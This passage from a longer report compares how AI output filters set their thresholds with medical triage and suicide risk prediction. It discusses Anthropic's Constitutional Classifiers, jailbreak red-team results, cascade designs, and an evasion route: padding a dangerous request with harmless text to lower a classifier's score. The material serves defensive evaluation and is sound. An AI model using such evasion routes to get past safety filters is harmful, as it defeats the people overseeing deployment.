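Here *p*<sub>t</sub> is the threshold probability, and the last fraction equals *c*/*L*. Vickers and colleagues illustrate the method with a prostate cancer test that finds 40% of dangerous cancers and wrongly flags 10% of men without one. If 10 of every 100 men have a dangerous cancer, the test finds 4 and raises 9 false alarms. At a 10% threshold, 9 false alarms offset one cancer found, so the net benefit is 3 cancers per 100 men. Biopsying everyone finds all 10 cancers but leads to 90 unnecessary biopsies, so its net benefit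 is zero.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. The next table lists these values for the company's filter, with net benefit measured in catastrophic exchanges caught per 100 million.

| Wrongful blocks that one averted catastrophe is worth | The filter | Blocking everything | Blocking nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −405 | −999,899 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 45 | −99,900 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 90 | −9,900 | 0 |
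| 1,000,000 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 million | 95 | 99 | 0 |

The filter is better than both blocking nothing and blocking everything if one catastrophe is as bad as somewhere between about 526 and 20 million wrongful blocks. An operator unsure whether the figure is 10,000 or a million can still conclude that the filter is worth running.

Choosing between two thresholds is harder. Suppose a lower threshold would give a sensitivity of 98% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. It would catch 3 more catastrophic exchanges but raise 450,000 more false alarms, so it is better only if one catastrophe is worse than 150,000 wrongful blocks. The operator who thinks a catastrophe could be as bad as anywhere from 10,000 to a million wrongful blocks can't tell which threshold is better.

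Net benefit penalises poor calibration, which measures of ranking ignore. A threshold chosen for accuracy alone can also have a low net benefit. One standard method chooses the threshold with the largest gap between sensitivity and false positive rate. In Rousson and Zumbrunn's data on 4,658 people in a heart study, 30% of whom died of heart disease within 30 years, that threshold was a predicted risk of 31%. For a doctor whose own threshold was much higher or lower, this cut-off was worse than treating no one or treating everyone. At a base rate of one in a million, the same method would treat one missed catastrophe as being as bad as about a million wrongful blocks, whatever the operator believed.

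### Can a guarantee replace the price?

Conformal risk control promises an upper limit on the average loss without assuming that the classifier's scores are calibrated. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a procedure that uses labelled examples to choose the least cautious setting that meets a target. For a filter, the loss is 1 for each catastrophic exchange it lets through and 0 otherwise. The procedure then picks the highest threshold *t* for which

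$$\frac{m(t)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where *n* is the number of labelled exchanges, *m*(*t*) the number of catastrophic ones among them that score below *t*, and *α* the target. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next exchange is a miss.

One test used 1,000 medical images to set a 10% limit on the average share of a growth that a program failed to mark. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the program missed an average of 9.87%.

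A limit of one in a million is much more demanding. Even if the filter misses nothing in the sample, 1/(*n* + 1) must be at most one in a million, so *n* must be at least 999,999. With fewer examples, the procedure falls back to its most cautious setting and blocks everything. Even this limit is too loose for the invented company. One in a million of its exchanges is catastrophic, so a filter that blocks nothing already meets the limit. To guarantee that the filter lets through at most 5% of the catastrophic exchanges, the company would need a limit of 5 in 100 million and about 20 million labelled exchanges.

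The company could instead apply the procedure to catastrophic exchanges alone. Limiting the average miss rate to 5% then takes only 19 examples, although an unlucky set of 19 could give a threshold with a much higher miss rate. The Neyman-Pearson formula, which limits the chance of a miss rate above 5% to 5%, requires 59. Both numbers are valid only if the examples and the future cases come from the same source. Examples written by a language model or by paid testers don't meet this condition, and attackers will look for requests unlike any of the examples.

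The procedure also assumes that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. This is true if the loss counts only misses, but a loss that also counts false alarms can rise as the threshold falls. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail almost completely for such losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to stable procedures, roughly those for which leaving out one example hardly changes the loss.

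In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), an engineer chooses among *m* possible thresholds using *n* examples, and the average loss can exceed the target by an amount proportional to the square root of log(*m*)/*n*. With 100 thresholds and 10,000 examples, that excess is about 2 percentage points if the constant is 1. Reducing it to one in a million would take several trillion examples.

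### Anthropic's first system

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are an example of how a company sets thresholds. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype that prioritized stopping attacks over avoiding false alarms. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

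The next version used the Neyman-Pearson approach with three limits on false positives instead of one. The researchers tried combinations of thresholds for the request and response classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within those limits. The filter could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives on WildChat conversations with several turns and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that cautious models often refuse. On single-turn WildChat requests, the false positive rate could be at most 5%.

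In automated tests about chemical weapons, the model with classifiers refused over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. In 5,000 live conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic said in its 2025 announcement of the system that this increase was not statistically significant. The effect was larger on chemistry questions, so an average over all traffic understates the effect on chemists. In a week-long public test, 4 of 339 participants got past the filter on all eight questions.

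Sharma and colleagues also trained an improved filter on the prototype's wider set of weapons topics. It refused about 1.74% of live traffic and let through fewer of the testers' recorded attacks than the prototype, though the testers hadn't designed those attacks to beat the improved filter. A better classifier can reduce both missed attacks and wrongful refusals, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

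### A first stage that doesn't refuse

The 2025 system increased the computation needed for responses by 23.7%. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues used the two-stage design described earlier, known as a cascade. A false alarm at the first stage uses only some computing time, so *c* is smaller there and the expected-cost rule gives a lower threshold.

In its first cascade, Anthropic limited misses by setting the first-stage threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks. To limit false alarms, it set the second-stage threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat when that stage was used alone. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. In the final system, a probe replaced the first-stage classifier and sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

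A low first threshold matters because the second stage cannot catch exchanges that the first one misses. If the first stage catches 98% of catastrophic exchanges and the second catches 97% of those, the cascade catches about 95%.

Kramár and colleagues let their first stage, a probe, decide some requests on its own. It allows requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and passes only the requests in between to a language model. Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using Flash on every request, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error mostly overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for the lower error. Beyond a certain point, sending more requests to the language model increased the error.

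A second stage can also look better than it is if the filters being compared refuse different shares of harmless requests. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a two-stage filter that refused 4.0% of harmless requests and answered 5.6% of unsafe ones. A single-threshold version, retuned to the same 4.0% refusal rate, answered only 4.6% of the unsafe requests. Tuning all the thresholds of the two-stage filter together improved its results and sent fewer exchanges to the second stage, but the gains were modest, and the researchers measured them on the same data they used to choose the thresholds.

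### What Anthropic's published rates measure

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. A failure here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Failures / testers' queries | Failures per 1,000 queries | Live traffic refused | Computing overhead (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 13 / 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
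| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 / 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| First cascade | 5 / 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final cascade with probe | 1 / 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in compute is large and clear. The evidence on attacks is weaker, because the final system's failure rate is based on one failure in 198,000 queries. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand queries, and the top of that range is above the older system's rate. The three newer systems together had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, a rate less than half the older system's. The target questions, payments and guarded models also changed between tests, which could account for some of the difference.

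One failure in 198,000 queries doesn't mean that the filter catches 99.9995% of harmful exchanges, because testers send many queries while developing one attack, and most of those would have failed even without the filter. An operator therefore can't use that figure as the filter's sensitivity in the expected-cost rule.

Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model when a chemical-weapons filter was tested on 5,000 conversations. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that a later filter for a wider range of weapons flagged during a month of shadow deployment, when it scored live traffic without acting on it. A conversation can contain many queries, so the same filter would show a higher rate per conversation than per query.

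The table gives a fairer baseline in Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of live traffic. The final system refused 0.050%, about a third less, though even these figures come from different periods and models. The final system also refused more than the two intermediate ones, so some of its apparent advantage against attacks may come from a stricter setting.

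## What does emergency triage show about missed cases and false alarms?

Emergency triage shows that a grading system can rate more than a quarter of patients too urgent and still miss a third of the critically ill. In emergency departments, a nurse usually does triage, quickly sorting patients by how soon they need care. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they turn out to be, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. Hospitals can count both errors because they find out what happens to patients afterward.

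### How a patient gets a grade

Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels, with 1 the most urgent. In the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the nurse takes up to four decisions in order:

- A: Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention at once, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient is level 1.
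- B: Is the patient likely to deteriorate, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is level 2.
- C: How many kinds of resources, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous fluids, will the patient need? Two or more mean level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5.
- D: Are the vital signs dangerous? If an adult's pulse is above 100, for example, the nurse considers a more urgent level.

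A 22-year-old with pain in the lower right abdomen will probably need blood tests, fluids and a scan, which puts the patient at level 3. If the patient's pulse is 120, the nurse has to consider level 2. The first two levels depend on danger and the other three mostly on expected workload, so the five levels don't measure a single quantity.

In the Manchester Triage System, which is common in Europe, the nurse picks a flowchart for the presenting complaint, such as headache or chest pain, and works down a list of signs, beginning with the most urgent. The first sign that applies sets one of five colours. Each colour has a maximum wait, from none for red to four hours for blue, with 10 minutes for orange. ESI sets no time limits. BingoGuard's rubrics also differ by topic, but its top grade covers both nerve agents and curses. Manchester's colours are comparable between complaints because patients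 with the same colour have the same maximum wait, whether they have a headache or chest pain.

It is hard to tell which of the two systems is safer. *Comment on van Wegen et al.* (Mirhaghi, 2025) discusses a comparison that reported in-hospital mortality of 6.3% in Manchester's least urgent category and 0.8% in ESI's. The researchers who made the comparison suggested that ESI carries less risk of under-triage. But ESI reserves its lowest level for patients who should need no tests, so the two categories contain different kinds of patients.

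British hospitals use a third method, the National Early Warning Score, mainly to spot patients who are getting worse. Staff give 0 to 3 points for each of six measurements, such as pulse and breathing rate, and 2 more if the patient is on oxygen. Suppose a patient takes 22 breaths a minute (2 points) and has a pulse of 115 (2), a blood oxygen level of 94% (1), a systolic blood pressure of 105 (1) and a temperature of 38.5°C (1). No single reading is alarming, but the total of 7 triggers an emergency response.

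Adding up points can also hide one very bad reading among normal ones, as can happen on Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks. To guard against this, the early warning score has a separate rule that 3 points on any one measurement trigger an urgent review, whatever the total.

### Five million visits

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of ESI's accuracy. It covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments run by the health system Kaiser Permanente in northern California. The researchers judged each grade by the care the patient later received. Eight emergency doctors and nurses first ranked treatments by how ill a patient must be to need them. The top rank was lifesaving treatment within an hour of arrival, such as a ventilator or a blood transfusion. The second included the same treatments given later,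 and certain drugs for critical conditions. The table lists both ranks as critical treatment.

| Level given | Under-triage if the patient had | Over-triage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | fewer than two kinds of resources and no critical treatment |
| 2 | lifesaving treatment within an hour | fewer than two kinds of resources |
| 3 | any critical treatment | fewer than two kinds of resources |
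| 4 | two or more kinds of resources, any ranked treatment, or a hospital admission | no resources |
| 5 | any resource, any ranked treatment, or a hospital admission | (not possible) |

A computer applied these definitions to the medical records. Clinicians reviewed 200 of the records without seeing the computer's classifications, and their own matched 96% of the time.

By these definitions, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%, or nearly nine visits rated too urgent for each one rated not urgent enough. Sax and colleagues counted only about a third of the under-triage and a quarter of the over-triage as meaningful. Meaningful over-triage included giving level 2 or 3 to a patient who went home without needing any resources.

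The 3.3% under-triage rate is low partly because it is a share of all visits, and most patients aren't critically ill. Among patients who had critical treatment, only 65.9% had been triaged at level 1 or 2. Nurses had put the other third in the middle or at the bottom of the scale, including stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs and were graded level 4. If an AI company reported missed catastrophes as a share of all traffic, the rate would be tiny even if it missed all of them.

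Of the patients who didn't have critical treatment, 83.4% were correctly kept out of the top two levels. Calculated from these rates and the number of patients at each level, about 3% of all patients had critical treatment, as did about one in nine of those graded 1 or 2. Most alarms are therefore false in triage too, although its base rate is about 30,000 times the one in a million assumed for the invented AI company.

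The share of the sickest patients caught depended heavily on the cutoff. Of those who needed lifesaving treatment within an hour, nurses assigned only 39% to level 1, the top level, and another 47% to level 2. Acting on both levels would therefore have caught 86% of these patients, rather than 39% with level 1 alone. Similarly, an output filter that blocks only its top grade could let through many dangerous exchanges that it graded one level lower.

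Some groups of patients were more likely to be both under-triaged and over-triaged. After adjusting for other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage than White patients and a 4.6% higher risk of over-triage. Black men had a 41% higher risk of under-triage than White women. Younger patients and those from poorer neighbourhoods also had more errors of both kinds. Nurses were probably worse at telling urgent cases from others in these groups, which moving the threshold wouldn't fix. A stricter threshold alone would have raised under-triage but lowered over-triage, and both were higher. An AI company could check for the same pattern among groups such as users writing in different languages.

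The largest group of under-triaged patients should have been level 2 but were given level 3. Many of them needed concentrated sugar for low blood glucose, and more than half of those were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug. Sax and colleagues therefore suggest showing the nurse a warning when a patient takes such drugs.

The study has limits that matter for anyone borrowing its method. Sax and colleagues judged nurses as if they could have known everything that happened later, so some of the errors they counted were unavoidable. They also note that over-triage may lead doctors to order more tests. A patient who gets two unneeded tests because of a level 3 grade then counts as correctly triaged. Finally, they didn't measure whether under-triaged patients fared worse.

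### How consistent are the nurses?

Nurses often choose the wrong triage level. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which they assigned the correct level 59% of the time, and another in which they were right about 43% of the time at decision B, which separates high-risk patients from the rest. In one study it cites, more experienced nurses tended to under-triage and less experienced ones to over-triage.

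Accuracy doesn't determine agreement. Two nurses who are each right 59% of the time could agree on every patient, if they make identical mistakes, or on as few as 18%. Agreement studies also differ in what the second rater sees. In *Validity and Reliability of Emergency Severity Index and Conventional Three-Tier Triage System* (Lim, Ab Wahab and Kueh, 2020), junior paramedics in Malaysia graded patients on arrival, and senior paramedics later regraded them from the records. The seniors couldn't notice symptoms that the juniors hadn't recorded, so this design can make agreement look better than it would be at the bedside. Reviewers who see only the excerpt that a filter has saved also can't notice what was left out.

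Sax and colleagues found that the under-triage rate varied threefold between the 21 departments, although all used the same scale. Crowding may be one reason. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that nurses have tended to grade by how many beds are free, and that colleagues sometimes press them to downgrade a patient when the department is full. The association dropped two questions from decision B in 2023, partly so that nurses would grade the patient's condition rather than the availability of beds. AI companies face a similar temptation to lower severity grades when human reviewers can't keep up with a filter's flags. Raising the threshold instead would be an open decision that others could check, and it wouldn't spoil the data used to train and test the classifier.

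### The trauma standard

Trauma services set an explicit tolerance for each kind of error. Paramedics must decide whether to take an injured person to a trauma centre, a hospital with surgeons and equipment ready for severe injuries. Under-triage means sending a severely injured patient elsewhere, and over-triage means taking someone to a trauma centre who doesn't need it. The Committee on Trauma of the American College of Surgeons regards under-triage below 5% and over-triage below 35% as optimal, though an earlier limit for over-triage was 50%. The tolerance for over-triage is higher because it mainly wastes staff time and money, while under-triage can kill the patient.

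Whether an injury was serious becomes clear only after diagnosis, usually from an Injury Severity Score above 15. The score is the sum of the squared grades of the worst injury in each of the three most badly hurt parts of the body. Squaring the grades keeps several moderate injuries from outweighing a grave one. A single grade 4 injury scores 16 and counts as serious, while three grade 2 injuries score 12 and do not.

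The 35% limit on over-triage has two possible meanings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 injured people are seriously hurt, and paramedics take 95 of those to a trauma centre. If over-triage is the share of people with minor injuries who are also taken there, the limit allows 315 of them (35% of 900), and at that limit 23% of arrivals are seriously hurt. If it is the share of arrivals who have minor injuries, the limit allows about 51 of them, and 65% of arrivals are seriously hurt. Researchers have used both definitions, so two services that report the same rate may perform very differently.

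The same ambiguity affects under-triage. Ambulance studies divide the missed patients by all the seriously injured, which gives 5% in this example. Hospitals reviewing when they called the full trauma team often divide instead by all the patients treated without it. On that measure, a service that never called the team would have an under-triage rate of only 10%.

Real trauma systems miss the 5% target by a wide margin. A study of more than 93,000 adults who first went to US hospitals without a trauma centre between 2001 and 2005 put under-triage at 69% and over-triage at 53%, according to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review. These patients were already in the wrong kind of hospital or had minor injuries, so the figures describe transfer decisions rather than the work of paramedics. In 2025, the American College of Surgeons reported that a third of severely injured US patients were first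 treated at a non-trauma hospital or a Level III centre, which offers less comprehensive care. Fewer than half of those patients were then transferred to a top-level centre. Distance probably explains some of this, since an ambulance can't always reach a large centre in time.

The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) also sets rules for the response inside the hospital. Eight criteria must trigger the highest level of response, including a gunshot wound to the chest and a systolic blood pressure below 90. The last is the emergency doctor's discretion, so a doctor can trigger the response for a patient who meets none of the others. In larger centres, a surgeon must then reach the bedside within 15 minutes at least 80% of the time. Each centre must also review whether it called the trauma team for the right patients, as well as missed injuries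 and every death.

### Triage by machine

Language models make many of the same errors. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), seven models graded 39,375 patients from a Greek hospital, and the researchers compared these grades with the ESI levels doctors had assigned. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.176 for GPT-5 in its instant mode to 0.467 for DeepSeek v3.1. All the models leaned towards over-triage. The doctors' grades may have been wrong, and the models had only the information the doctors had recorded. DeepSeek's result excludes the 9.6% of cases for which it gave an unusable answer.

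The models also had to choose a clinic for each patient. Claude Sonnet 4, which did best at this task, had an F1 score of 0.87 for eye cases but 0.19 for the shock room, where the most critical patients go. It seems to have recognised the subject of a complaint more easily than its severity, although it did even worse on orthopaedics, at 0.02. A harm classifier could likewise be good at detecting when a text is about pathogens but poor at judging how dangerous it is.

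In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health service on written cases. In cases with one correct answer, 93% of the semi-urgent responses and 77% of the urgent ones were right. The service under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases. Errors at the ends of a scale can only go towards the middle, but that doesn't explain why there were so many. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that extreme cases may have been scarce in the training data. Such cases are also scarce in the training data for harm classifiers.

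The 52% comes from only two emergencies, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each had two written versions, and each version was tested 16 times. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test on four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the service made no such errors in 128 responses. It apparently recognised classic emergencies but missed those where the danger came from how the illness was developing.

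The service also has a feature much like an output filter, a banner that offers a crisis line to users who mention suicide. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to a patient who had thought of taking pills, but in none of the 16 when the same message also included normal laboratory results, which were irrelevant to the danger. Developers can test a filter the same way, by adding harmless text to a dangerous request and checking whether the score falls.

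Newer models do better on average, but they still miss serious cases that the average doesn't show. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested three models on questions about breathing problems. Weighted kappa was 0.92 for ChatGPT-5.5 and 0.84 for Grok 4.1, which many researchers would call almost perfect agreement. Yet ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of its 50 high-risk cases and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11.

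Other studies measure only ranking. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini read notes on pairs of children and picked the sicker child 73% of the time. That helps decide whom to see first, but not whether either child can safely wait. A filter has to make the second kind of decision because it judges each exchange separately, as it arrives.

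### What an output filter can borrow

Trauma services publish a limit for each kind of error, and AI companies could do the same. A company could, for example, aim to miss no more than 5% of catastrophic exchanges and to flag no more than 0.05% of legitimate ones. Each limit needs a stated denominator, since the trauma figures are ambiguous without one. Companies can't copy the trauma numbers, because a filter that flagged 35% of legitimate exchanges would be useless, but the expected-cost rule can help them choose their own. A target can be worth having even when nobody meets it, since trauma care's 5% limit makes its failures visible.

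A grade is also more useful if it comes with an action and a deadline. For a filter, the top grade could mean blocking the response at once and having a person read the exchange within an hour, and the next grade could mean falling back to a weaker model and reviewing the exchange within a day. Grades defined this way would be comparable across topics, as Manchester's colours are across complaints. Any two grades with the same action and deadline could be merged. The trauma centres' 80% rule adds a way to check whether staff meet the deadline.

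Triage grades are also provisional. Until a doctor sees the patient, the nurse can change the ESI level if the patient's condition changes, and must record the change, the reason and what was done. A filter could similarly rescore a conversation as it develops and return a wrongly rerouted user to the stronger model.

Reassessment is riskier for a filter, because a malicious user can supply reassuring context. Even honest reassurance can mislead a model. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health's advice on borderline cases shifted in 13.3% of responses, compared with 3.3% without the remark. Nearly all the shifted advice stayed within what doctors considered acceptable, but those patients weren't trying to deceive the model. A cautious operator might let new context raise a score but require stronger evidence, such as a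 verified employer, before lowering it.

### Where the comparison fails

Emergency departments see serious cases often. Across the study's 5.3 million visits, the Kaiser departments treated about 28,000 patients who needed lifesaving care within an hour, or roughly 270 per department each year. At a base rate of one in a million, the same number of AI exchanges would include about five catastrophic ones. A hospital can therefore estimate its sensitivity separately for different conditions and groups of patients, while an AI company would struggle to estimate a single overall figure from live traffic.

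Hospitals also find most of their missed cases, because under-triaged patients usually still see a doctor. A filter's misses look like ordinary answers, and nobody examines them unless a later check or an actual attack draws attention to them.

False alarms also harm different people in the two settings. An over-triaged patient is seen sooner while others in the waiting room wait longer, but a filter's false alarm harms the user it flags, who may get no answer. High rates of over-triage in medicine are therefore a poor justification for over-triggering in filters. Falling back to a weaker model is closer to triage than refusing is, because the user still gets some help.

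An under-triaged patient may suffer badly from the delay, but staff can still notice a change and act while the patient waits. Once a filter lets a dangerous answer through, the user can copy it, and closing the account afterwards won't delete the copy.

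## What does suicide risk prediction show about rare outcomes?

A suicide risk model can rank people well and give accurate probabilities even though nearly everyone it flags survives and most deaths occur among people it doesn't flag. Suicide is much rarer than the emergencies that triage nurses look for. But health systems learn of most deaths, so researchers can check these models against millions of records. Researchers still disagree about whether a risk score should affect who gets care.

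### Fifty years of risk ratings

Clinicians have long used questionnaires and their own judgement to rate patients as high or low risk. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, describe a 1983 study in which Alex Pokorny rated patients this way and then followed them. Of the high-risk predictions, 96.3% were false alarms, and more than half of the suicides were in the low-risk group. Carter, Milner and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, pooled studies of risk scales and found a precision of 5.5% for suicide. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* summarises meta-analyses by Large and others, in which clinicians had rated nearly half of the patients who later died by suicide as low risk.

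*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) calls traditional clinical detection of suicide risk "hardly better than chance". It cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Franklin and colleagues that covers 50 years of research on risk factors.

Prediction also gets worse as the outcome gets more serious. *A direct comparison of theory-driven and machine learning prediction of suicide* pooled 264 results from models based on theories of suicide. The odds ratio, where 1 means that a model gives no information, was 2.87 for suicidal thoughts, 1.42 for attempts and 1.07 for deaths. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* found a similar drop for a machine-learning method. The method's area under the ROC curve was 0.741 for a combined outcome that included less serious events, but 0.665 for deaths alone.

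### A calibrated model whose alarms are mostly false

Simon and colleagues used the health records of 3 million patients in seven US health systems. The records covered nearly 20 million outpatient visits, either to mental health specialists or to primary care doctors who recorded a mental health diagnosis. They fitted logistic regressions to 65% of the visits, using past diagnoses, prescriptions, hospital stays and questionnaire answers, and tested the models on the other 35%. For suicide deaths within 90 days of a specialist visit, the area under the ROC curve was 0.861. The next table compares the predicted and observed risks for those visits.

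| Visits ranked by score | Predicted risk of death | Observed risk | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 0.654% | 0.694% | 12% |
| Next 0.5% | 0.638% | 0.595% | 11% |
| Next 4% | 0.162% | 0.167% | 25% |
| Next 5% | 0.068% | 0.088% | 16% |
| Next 15% | 0.031% | 0.029% | 16% |
| Next 25% | 0.014% | 0.015% | 13% |
| Bottom half | 0.003% | 0.003% | 6% |

The predicted risks are close to the observed risks in every band, including the top one. But if a clinic flagged the 1% of visits with the highest predicted risk, a death would follow only 0.62% of them, or one in 160, and the clinic would miss 77% of the deaths. This is consistent with good calibration because the top scores were also below 1%, so anyone who read them as probabilities would expect almost every alarm to be false.

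The test may have been somewhat easy because the researchers split the data by visit, so the same patient could have visits in both the training and test data. Calibration was worse where there were fewer deaths. In the 0.5% of primary care visits with the highest predicted risk, the predicted risk was 0.536% and the observed risk was 0.435%.

The study still shows that researchers can check calibration for a rare outcome if they have enough cases. About one specialist visit in 4,200 preceded a suicide, and the researchers had 854 such visits to test against.

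### What the reviews of machine learning found

*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 17 studies of 64 models, with more than 14 million participants. Most models scored at least 0.80 on overall classification, but most had a precision of 1% or less in predicting suicide deaths. The reviewers concluded that the models weren't ready for clinical use.

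Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies containing about 249,000 cases of suicide and hospital-treated self-harm. In studies that followed groups of patients over time, machine learning models caught 45% of suicides and wrongly flagged about 5% of other people. Precision was 6%, about the same as for the older scales. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias.

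Even 6% is probably too high for most uses. It assumes that 0.7% of people die by suicide, a figure that appears to come partly from studies that deliberately included a large share of suicides. Spittal and colleagues also calculated the precision, in different populations, of a model that is ten times as likely to flag someone who will have the outcome as someone who won't. By Bayes' rule, its precision would be 0.1% for suicide in the general population over a year, 17% for suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm, and 66% for repeated self-harm after such treatment.

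Study design also affected the results. Case-control studies compare people who have harmed themselves with a separately chosen group who haven't. For self-harm, the models in these studies had a pooled sensitivity of 82%, compared with 46% in studies that followed whole groups of patients. Sensitivity doesn't depend on the base rate, so a more likely reason for the gap is that some case-control studies compared very different people, such as emergency patients who had attempted suicide and healthy volunteers. Tests that compare machine-written weapons requests with ordinary chats could overstate a filter's sensitivity in the same way.

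Spittal and colleagues conclude that machine learning is no better than traditional scales, but Simon and colleagues' results suggest some improvement. In earlier work by Simon's group, the 6% of patients who most often reported thoughts of death or self-harm on a depression questionnaire accounted for 35% of later attempts and deaths. The 5% of specialist visits that the group's model scored highest accounted for 43% of attempts and 48% of deaths. Comparing methods at similar flag rates is more informative than comparing precisions from different populations.

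More complex models may not help much. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* found that more detail about the timing of events did not improve prediction from health records.

### Should a risk score decide who gets care?

NICE, the body that advises the health service in England, published its guideline *Self-harm* in 2022. According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, the NICE guideline tells staff not to use risk tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. Staff should instead assess each person's needs and how to keep that person safe.

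Spittal and colleagues defend this position. They argue that a high threshold gives intensive care mostly to people who wouldn't have died and denies it to most of those who will die. Some treatments, including cognitive behavioural therapy and safety planning, reduce repeated self-harm without anyone first ranking the patients. A low rating can also be falsely reassuring. Nielssen and colleagues similarly want services to define an adequate standard of care and try to give it to every patient.

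According to NB Medical, which trains family doctors, later guidance from NHS England calls fixed risk categories "unacceptable". The guidance notes that staff had rated 80% of the mental health patients who died by suicide as low risk at their last contact. This shows the danger of withholding care because of a low rating, but the ratings could still be useful. If staff rated 95% of all patients as low risk, for example, the other 5% would be nearly five times as likely to die by suicide as the rest.

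On the other side, the epidemiologist Ronald Kessler argued, in a reply cited in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021), that a prediction's value depends on how bad the outcome is and how well the response works, as well as on accuracy. Simon and colleagues add that doctors already accept similar precision from tools that predict strokes and heart disease. They propose extra assessment when the predicted risk of an attempt within 90 days exceeds 5%, and a safety plan when it exceeds 10%. Kessler and colleagues do call the existing suicide prediction tools "suboptimal" in *Suicide prediction models* (2019), but Ross and colleagues think several are accurate enough to try out in pilot programmes.

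The two sides disagree partly because they have different patients in mind. The NICE guideline covers people who have already harmed themselves. They are few enough for a clinician to assess each one, so a score that excludes some of them can do real damage. Ross and colleagues consider everyone with a primary care doctor, which is too many people for any health system to give each a full psychiatric assessment. A score that brings some of them extra help takes nothing away from the rest, unless staff treat a low score as a reason to worry less.

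### How accurate is accurate enough?

Ross and colleagues simulated US primary care patients to find out how accurate a model must be to justify its cost. They compared two responses for flagged patients. One was a safety plan with follow-up phone calls, which cuts suicide attempts by 17% and costs $96 per patient. The other was cognitive behavioural therapy, which cuts attempts by 53% and costs $1,088. Every flagged patient also has a $76 appointment first. They counted a response as worthwhile if it cost at most $150,000 for each added year of life in full health.

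At a false positive rate of 5%, the phone calls were worthwhile if the model's sensitivity was at least 17%. The risks in the simulation imply that about 226 of every 100,000 patients will attempt suicide within a year. At 17% sensitivity, the model would flag about 38 of them and about 4,990 other patients, for a precision of about 0.8%.

The appointments and calls cost about $860,000 and prevent about 6.5 attempts. Roughly 9% of attempts are fatal, so about 0.57 deaths are prevented. Preventing the attempts also saves nearly $70,000 in treatment, so the net cost is about $1.4 million per death prevented. That is within the limit if preventing a death adds about nine years of healthy life.

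Therapy needs a precision of 1.7%. Both thresholds fit a version of the expected-cost rule:

$$\text{precision needed} = \frac{\text{cost per flagged person}}{\text{share of harm prevented} \times \text{value of preventing one case}}$$

In both cases, the value of preventing one attempt works out at about $130,000. Including the appointment, therapy costs about six times as much per flagged patient as the phone calls, but it prevents nearly three times as many attempts, so it needs only about twice the precision. The rule applies to the flagged group as a whole, so the response may not be worthwhile for people who only just crossed the threshold.

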